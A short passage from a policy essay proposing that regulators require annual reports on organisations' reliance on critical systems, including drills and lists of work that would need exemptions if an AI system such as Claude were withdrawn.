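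Some of the information regulators need is simple enough to put in an annual report: the date and result of the last drill, the number of staff who have recently done the work unaided, and the supplier of each system the organisation could not go a week without. Suppliers' names matter because a hospital cannot see on its own whether the neighbouring hospital it plans to rely on uses the same product.

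The Defense Department ordered its contractors to report how far they relied on Anthropic only after it had decided to remove Claude. A regulator could instead ask organisations every year, before any dispute or accident, to list the work for which they would request an exemption if they had to stop using a system in six months. Organisations would have some reason to keep their lists short, to look well prepared, so inspectors would need to check a few of them with drills. If the lists still grew each year, withdrawing the system would be getting harder, and the regulator would know in which kinds of work.
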